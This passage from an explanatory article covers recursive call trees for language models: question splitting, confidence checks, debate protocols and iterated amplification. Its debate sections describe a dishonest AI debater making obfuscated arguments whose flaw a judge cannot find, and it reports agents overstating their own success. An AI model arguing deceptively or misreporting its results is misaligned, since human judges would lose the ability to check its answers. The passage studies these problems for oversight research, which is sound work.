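The method also adapted its depth to the problem. In the crafting game, successful runs used 1.9 levels on average for recipes of depth 2 and 2.8 for recipes of depth 3, counting the first attempt as a level.

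*PruneRAG* (Jiao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to questions that require facts from several documents. Its system searches for documents, drafts an answer and keeps it if the model is confident enough. Otherwise, it tries to split the question in two. These are the results with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of such questions.

| Method | Exact answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
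| Never split | 49.0% | 1 |
| Always split | 42.0% | 5.3 |
| Split when the model thinks it necessary | 53.4% | 1.9 |
| The same, with a confidence check | 56.6% | 2.0 |

Always splitting did worse than never splitting, and it took more than five times as many searches. Most of the improvement over always splitting came from giving the model the option to answer directly. The confidence check added another 3.2 points.

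Failures are easiest to detect in formal mathematics, because a program called Lean can check every proof. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, used it in a recursive system:

1. A specialised prover model makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they all fail, a general reasoning model writes an outline with gaps for smaller claims. Lean checks that the theorem would follow from those claims before the system tries to prove them.
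3. The prover makes four attempts at each claim.
4. If these fail, the reasoning model judges whether the claim is true. If it seems false, the system goes back to the outline.
5. Otherwise, the reasoning model tries to write a short proof. If that fails too, the system splits the claim in the same way, down to a maximum depth.

The system proved 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard benchmark, and 462 of the 660 harder problems in PutnamBench. On miniF2F, the same prover on its own solved 74.6% with four attempts and 92.2% with 8,192. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the full system also used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a similar procedure to prove that programs are correct.

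### When failures go unnoticed

The estimate of 4 calls assumes that the system detects every failure. Suppose instead that it detects only some failures, and that a split question is answered correctly only if all five sub-answers are correct.

| Share of failures detected | Expected calls | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 100% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 89% |
| None | 1 | 85% |

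When the check misses a failure, the run makes fewer calls, so a drop in calls can mean that the system has started accepting bad answers. False alarms increase the number of calls. If the check catches every failure but also rejects one correct answer in ten, 23.5% of attempts lead to a split and the effective branching factor rises to 1.175. The expected number of calls is then about 12 at a depth limit of 6 and about 840 at a limit of 30.

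Prasad and colleagues compared the model's own reports of success with the true results. The reports slightly overstated the success rate for household tasks and crafting, where the agent either has an object or doesn't. They overstated it by more than 30 points in the shopping task, where a product can partly match a request. The system therefore often stopped when it should have split the task.

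Jiao and colleagues measure confidence by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. They found that a threshold of 0.95 worked best, while thresholds below 0.5 accepted answers too early. This measure can accept a wrong answer if the model is confident in it, and it can miss a doubtful word in a long answer. If a four-token answer has three tokens at 99% and one at 70%, its confidence is 0.91 and the system rejects it. With 19 tokens at 99% and one at 70%, the confidence is 0.97 and the system accepts the answer.

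Even when the system detects a failure, it may split the question badly. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that 103 of 120 manually checked splits by Qwen2.5-72B were valid. If one split in seven were invalid in the example above, only about 95% of final answers would be right, even with perfect detection of failed attempts. Splitting also doesn't supply facts that the model lacks. If a question fails because of this, its sub-questions may fail too, and the branch will then keep growing until it reaches a limit.

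### Following only the disputed branch

Checking an answer can take far fewer calls than producing it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. In the recursive version, one debater supports its answer with answers to sub-questions, and the other disputes one of them. The debate then continues on that sub-question alone until it reaches something the judge can check directly.

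Suppose a debater gives 1,761,309 as the answer to 351 * 5019. It supports this with 1,505,700 for 300 * 5019, 250,590 for 50 * 5019, and the remaining 5,019. The opponent disputes the second figure. The first debater defends it by saying that 5 * 5019 is 25,059 and adding a zero. The judge works out that 5 * 5019 is 25,095, so the first debater loses without anyone having to check 300 * 5019.

With b = 5 and depth 6, a debate opens 7 questions instead of the full tree's 19,531. A debate about a long chain of steps can also be short. One debater can state the result at the halfway point, and the debate continues with whichever half is in dispute. Twenty such choices narrow a million steps to one.

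*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge needs to read. Suppose one debater writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation with about a million gates, and the other points to an incorrect output. The judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check its output against its two inputs.

These 23 bits don't include the debaters' work, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, the first debater has to know the answers to the sub-questions, and the second has to recognise which answer is false. If they have to run the whole call tree to find out, the debate saves the judge's time but no model calls. This can still be worthwhile when the judge is a person and model calls are cheap.

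### Arguments that hide their flaw

The main objection is that a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. In the standard example, a number x is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but no known fast method on an ordinary computer finds its factors. The dishonest debater claims x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false for at least one range but can't tell which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such *obfuscated arguments* also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

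If the honest debater picks one of b branches at random at each of d levels, and only one path leads to the flaw, the chance of finding it is 1/b^d. With b = 5 and d = 6, it would take an average of 15,625 debates to catch the flaw once. Each debate follows a single path instead of the whole tree, but the number of debates needed grows exponentially with depth.

One earlier solution, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid this by following only one claim at each step. The *prover* splits the question into claims, and the *estimator* gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim to continue with and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward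 proportional to the estimator's error.

Suppose one of five claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 20% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 20 percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error is at most 4 points. The prover therefore gains little from hiding a flaw that it can't find. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, and needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover.

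An honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. If the conclusion depends on all five claims being true, ρ is 5. If it follows the majority of five sources that all agree, ρ is 5/3, because three of them would have to be wrong together. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ^d, where d is the depth. At depth 6, that factor is 15,625 in the first case and about 21 in the second.

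This makes the method a poor fit for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. The protocol may reject a correct argument that isn't stable enough, though an honest estimator can still defeat false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for less exact claims. Each claim also has to be split into only a few smaller ones, because going from 5 to 10 claims per level multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by more than 65,000.

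The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. The theorem is about an idealised game, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to use it in training language models.

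### Late failures, wrong guesses and longer waits

Postponing a question also postpones the discovery that it has no answer. A worker might create a malformed question and pass its locked answer into 40 later questions before any worker opens it. If the question then fails, all the work that relied on it may be useless. A quick check when the worker creates the question, such as confirming that the file it mentions exists, catches some of these failures.

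For the remaining sub-questions, Ought considered preparing two continuations each, one for success and one for failure. The program would start with the more likely one. If that turned out to be wrong, it would discard the dependent work and switch to the other. This is *speculative execution*, which processors use when they predict which instructions a program will need next. Ought also suggested guessing the form of a reply, such as "The answer is #1", or even its content.

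Guessing ahead saves time but requires extra calls. Suppose a sub-call takes 20 seconds and the work that uses its answer takes another 20. If the program guesses the answer correctly 80% of the time and starts both together, the average wait falls from 40 seconds to 24. It still has to run the sub-call to check the guess, and one time in five it has to repeat the later work. If five guesses build on each other, all of them are right only 33% of the time. A program should not take an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, until it has confirmed every guess behind that action.

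Skipping questions usually has the opposite effect on time, because the program has to see one answer before it can decide whether to ask the next. Asking in small batches is a compromise. For the earlier question that a single yes among five can settle, the averages are:

| Sub-questions asked at once | Calls | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

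In a deep tree, these differences multiply from level to level. Trying a question before splitting it also adds delay, since every failed attempt must finish before its sub-questions can start. In ADaPT, one attempt can take up to 20 steps. A task that is clearly too large for one call, such as processing a document that doesn't fit in the context, is better split immediately.

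## Training a model to replace the lower levels

Caching, pointers and lazy evaluation make a call tree smaller, but the remaining calls must run again for every new question. Training can do much of that work once, in advance. A developer answers a set of practice questions with a shallow tree, trains a model to give the same answers in a single call (a step called distillation), and then uses that model for the sub-calls in the next round. Each round replaces one level of the tree.

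*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method under the name *iterated amplification*. In the amplification step, an expert and several copies of the model work on a question together and answer it better than one copy could alone.

### One level per round

In one of their test problems, each of the 64 strings of six zeros and ones has a value of -1, 0 or 1. The model has to add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star stands for either digit. The expert replaces the first star with a 0 and then with a 1, asks for the sum for each new pattern, and adds the two sums. For a pattern of six stars, the full tree has 127 calls, 64 of which look up one string each.

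1. At first the model answers at random. A pattern with one star needs only two lookups, so the expert can answer it without the model's help, and the model learns from those answers.
2. A pattern with two stars then splits into two questions that the model can already answer in one call each. The model learns from the combined answers.
3. The same thing happens with three stars and so on, until the model can answer a pattern of six stars in one call.

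The experiment mixed patterns of all lengths from the start, so these stages overlapped. A short program served as the expert. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions, so that the program could be consulted less often. This learning took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the task.

On all five tasks, the system learned almost as fast as a model that needed tens of millions of correct answers for training. It used about twice as much computation per question because it had to produce its own training answers. These results show that the cycle can work when nobody supplies answers to the hard questions, but not that people can split real questions well enough, since the program's rules were written for small, exact problems.

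The game-playing program AlphaZero uses a similar cycle, in which a search finds better moves than the network alone would and the network learns to predict them. The winner of each game also gives the training an outside standard, whereas the only standard in iterated amplification is how the expert splits questions and combines the answers.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose b = 5 and each round uses 10,000 practice questions. Each question takes six calls, one to split it and combine the replies and five to answer the parts. Six rounds take 10,000 × 6 × 6 = 360,000 calls, or $43,200 at 12 cents each. Answering a single question takes 19,531 calls with a full tree of depth 6 and one call with the trained model, so the method breaks even after about 19 questions, not counting the computation for training.

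The main argument for distillation is that the number of calls no longer grows exponentially with depth. Each extra level adds 60,000 calls to the training, but would make a full tree about five times larger.

| Depth replaced | Calls to produce training answers | Calls per question in a full tree | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180,000 | 156 | 1,162 |
| 4 | 240,000 | 781 | 308 |
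| 6 | 360,000 | 19,531 | 19 |
| 10 | 600,000 | 12,207,031 | 1 |

At depth 10, producing all the training answers takes about a twentieth as many calls as one full tree. The method of splitting questions doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that the answers from ten copies working together are still worth learning from even if they are only 10% better than one copy's.

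The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. In the 2018 experiments, training on an answer took about as long as producing it. Counting that time would raise the break-even point at depth 6 from 19 questions to 37. With 50,000 practice questions per round instead of 10,000, it would be 93, not counting training. Compared with a tree that needs only 406 calls because it has a cache with a 50% hit rate, distillation takes 889 questions to break even.

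Most of the saving comes from the lowest levels, so a developer can stop after a few rounds and keep the upper levels as ordinary calls. For the tree of depth 6:

| Levels replaced | Calls to produce training answers | Calls left per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 3,906 | 4 |
| 2 | 120,000 | 781 | 7 |
| 3 | 180,000 | 156 | 10 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 6 | 16 |
| 6 | 360,000 | 1 | 19 |

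Two rounds of training remove 96% of the calls. The sixth round only reduces the calls per question from six to one, so it takes 12,000 questions to save the 60,000 calls that round uses.

### What one call can hold

A trained model can replace the reasoning done by the lower calls, but it would still need to read their text. If each of the 15,625 bottom calls reads its own text of 10,000 tokens, the tree reads 156 million tokens, far more than fits in one context. In the 2018 experiments, the model that learned the answers was given the whole problem, and only the expert worked from small pieces. Training also can't replace calls that search the web or run a program, because their results may be different for every question.

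Some computations are also too long for one call, even when the question is short. The theorems in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* imply that unlimited recursion can solve problems that a fixed model can't solve in a single unbroken context of polynomial size. No training method can remove that gap. In the earlier example of finding rooms for 20 meetings, a trained model might learn to guess a good timetable, which a program could check quickly. But confirming that no timetable works could still require a long search.

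How much a model can learn this way also depends on its size. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer of calls in a single round of training. Five copies of a model debated each problem, and a smaller model learned from the debates to answer alone. The trained model did 4.8% better on average than an ordinary single model, and only slightly worse than the full debate. The average gain was 4–6% on tasks like those in training and 1–3% on other tasks. Adding more debaters helped mainly when the model being trained was larger.

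The debaters all worked on the same question, so the study didn't test whether a model can replace a tree of sub-questions. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers could overfit, so the main experiments also used the debaters' reasoning. This suggests that the training data should include reasoning as well as answers. However, a model that writes out its reasoning needs more tokens per call, which offsets some of the saving.

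### Errors that carry into later rounds

In each round, the model learns from answers that the previous round's model helped to produce. Suppose every call is right 99% of the time, an answer needs all five sub-answers to be right, and the model learns to imitate the tree perfectly. After three rounds, the model is right 21% of the time, the same as the full tree of depth 3 in the earlier example. Distillation therefore reduces the computation needed without making the method more reliable.

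In practice, imitation adds mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always less accurate than the shallow tree it imitated. The shallow tree, in turn, was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than the model was on questions one level easier.

Training can also remove some errors. If the wrong answers are scattered at random, a model may learn the correct rule and treat them as exceptions. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this, though without a call tree, in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Over many rounds, a small model answered problems slightly harder than those it had trained on, then trained on its own answers.

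For addition with the digits written in reverse order, the model started with numbers of up to 16 digits and gained one digit per round. It reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy, without anyone checking its answers along the way. On mazes, the same procedure failed because errors built up from round to round. It worked when the researchers trained three models and kept only the answers on which all three agreed. The models then progressed from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30.

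The kind of error mattered too. When the researchers deliberately added mistakes, replacing an answer with a random number did less damage than dropping a digit or changing one slightly, the mistakes the model already tended to make. This is a bad sign for call trees, where copies of one model often make the same mistake.

Requiring agreement between three shallow trees would triple the calls in the earlier example to 1,080,000 and move the break-even point to 56 questions. This would still take far fewer calls than voting at every step of every future tree, but it can't catch a mistake that all three trees make.

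Errors also arise when the practice questions don't cover the sub-questions the model will receive. In the 2018 tasks, the researchers could choose the practice questions so that every sub-question was reasonably common. For open-ended work, nobody knows all the sub-questions in advance, so logs of real call trees are a sensible source of practice questions. A table of stored answers is exact but covers only questions that have already come up, whereas a trained model can also answer new ones but may be wrong.

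Repeating the training doesn't always help. *Ask to Distill* (2026) describes three rounds in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write code from a larger one. The second and third rounds together raised the average score by only 0.44 points, to 40.97%. This is only weak evidence against iterated amplification, because the larger model stayed the same throughout, whereas in iterated amplification the tree that acts as the teacher should improve each round.

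None of these recent experiments runs the whole 2018 cycle, in which a tree trains a model and the model then becomes part of a better tree. Nobody has yet tried that with a current language model and open-ended questions, so the break-even figures show only what distillation would save if it worked, and it is unknown how many rounds it would keep working.

### Losing the intermediate answers

Part of HCH's appeal was that a bad answer would have to pass through a series of steps that a person had chosen. Distillation gives up this advantage. Christiano and colleagues write that the hierarchy is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the model will generally solve problems differently from the tree. Its method may be better, since looking at a problem as a whole can be more efficient than dividing it, but a reviewer can no longer follow the steps.

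A developer can keep the trees that produced the training answers, but these show only how the training questions were answered. For a new question, the developer can split it once, have the trained model answer the five parts, and compare the combined result with the model's direct answer. This takes seven calls, including the direct answer. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a match is only weak evidence that the answers are correct, because the same model produced both.

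*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a related safeguard, in which a person working with copies of the model oversees the model every time the training target changes. This could catch a fault before later rounds build on it.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in a trained model. A program can delete a wrong entry from a table, along with everything that relied on it. In a trained model, the same mistake may influence many answers, and the safest fix is to retrain from the round where it first appeared. This is another reason to replace only the lower levels, since the upper ones still leave a readable record of how the question was divided.

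### Training models to delegate better

Most recent training for recursive systems instead aims to teach a model to use its sub-calls well. Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-Qwen3-8B this way. They had the much larger Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks three times each as an RLM, and kept 1,072 of the 2,250 runs after removing those that scored zero or ended after one turn. They then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate what the root did at each turn. The training took 48 hours of computing time on an H100 chip.

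On tasks unrelated to its training, the trained model scored a median of 28% higher than the original when both worked as RLMs, and its runs were more than three times as fast. Researchers often call this distillation too, because a small model learns from a large one, but it doesn't remove a level of the tree. The trained root still makes sub-calls, which rely on the model's existing abilities. The savings come from the root making better decisions and fewer mistakes.

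In the September 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, training didn't remove a level either, because the model with isolated sub-questions kept making recursive calls afterward. On computations 25% to 50% longer than any in training, that model was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the model that saw the complete record. On computations more than five times as long as any in training, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%. The recursive model was less accurate on these longer computations because some of its individual contexts were also longer than any it had trained on.

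These results are a reason for caution about replacing levels, because separate contexts protect against shortcuts and that protection disappears when one call has to do everything. But the experiments didn't test a distilled model, so they don't show how large the loss would be.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a larger model, RLM-27B, on artificial tasks. In some of these tasks, prepared answers replaced the sub-calls, so the root could learn to delegate without running them. The table gives averages over eight long-context benchmarks.

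| Measure | Before training | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| Runs with at least one sub-call | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Sub-calls per run | 87.3 | 98.5 |
| Root turns per run | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Total tokens per run | 721,000 | 385,000 |

The trained model made slightly more sub-calls but used about half as many tokens, mainly because the root finished in fewer turns. Better delegation can therefore reduce token use without shrinking the call tree.

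*Recursive Agent Optimization* trains the agents at every level. Each agent earns a reward for solving its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus based on the share of its sub-tasks that succeed. With a bonus weight of 0.4, an agent earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 if it solves its task and half its sub-tasks succeed. Using the share instead of the number avoids rewarding agents for creating more sub-tasks. But the formula doesn't penalize calls, so a developer who wants call trees that use little compute still needs a budget or a different reward. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), most other work that trains delegation stays at about depth 1.

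Training can also add levels. In another experiment, RLM-27B had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. It normally worked through them in one context and completed 55.2% of the chains. After extra training, it solved one task and passed the rest to a fresh RLM, which did the same, and the completion rate rose to 77.5%. Telling the model to work this way without the extra training lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%. The original model couldn't reliably solve the individual tasks, and the extra training lowered its completion rate from 19.3% to 9.9%.
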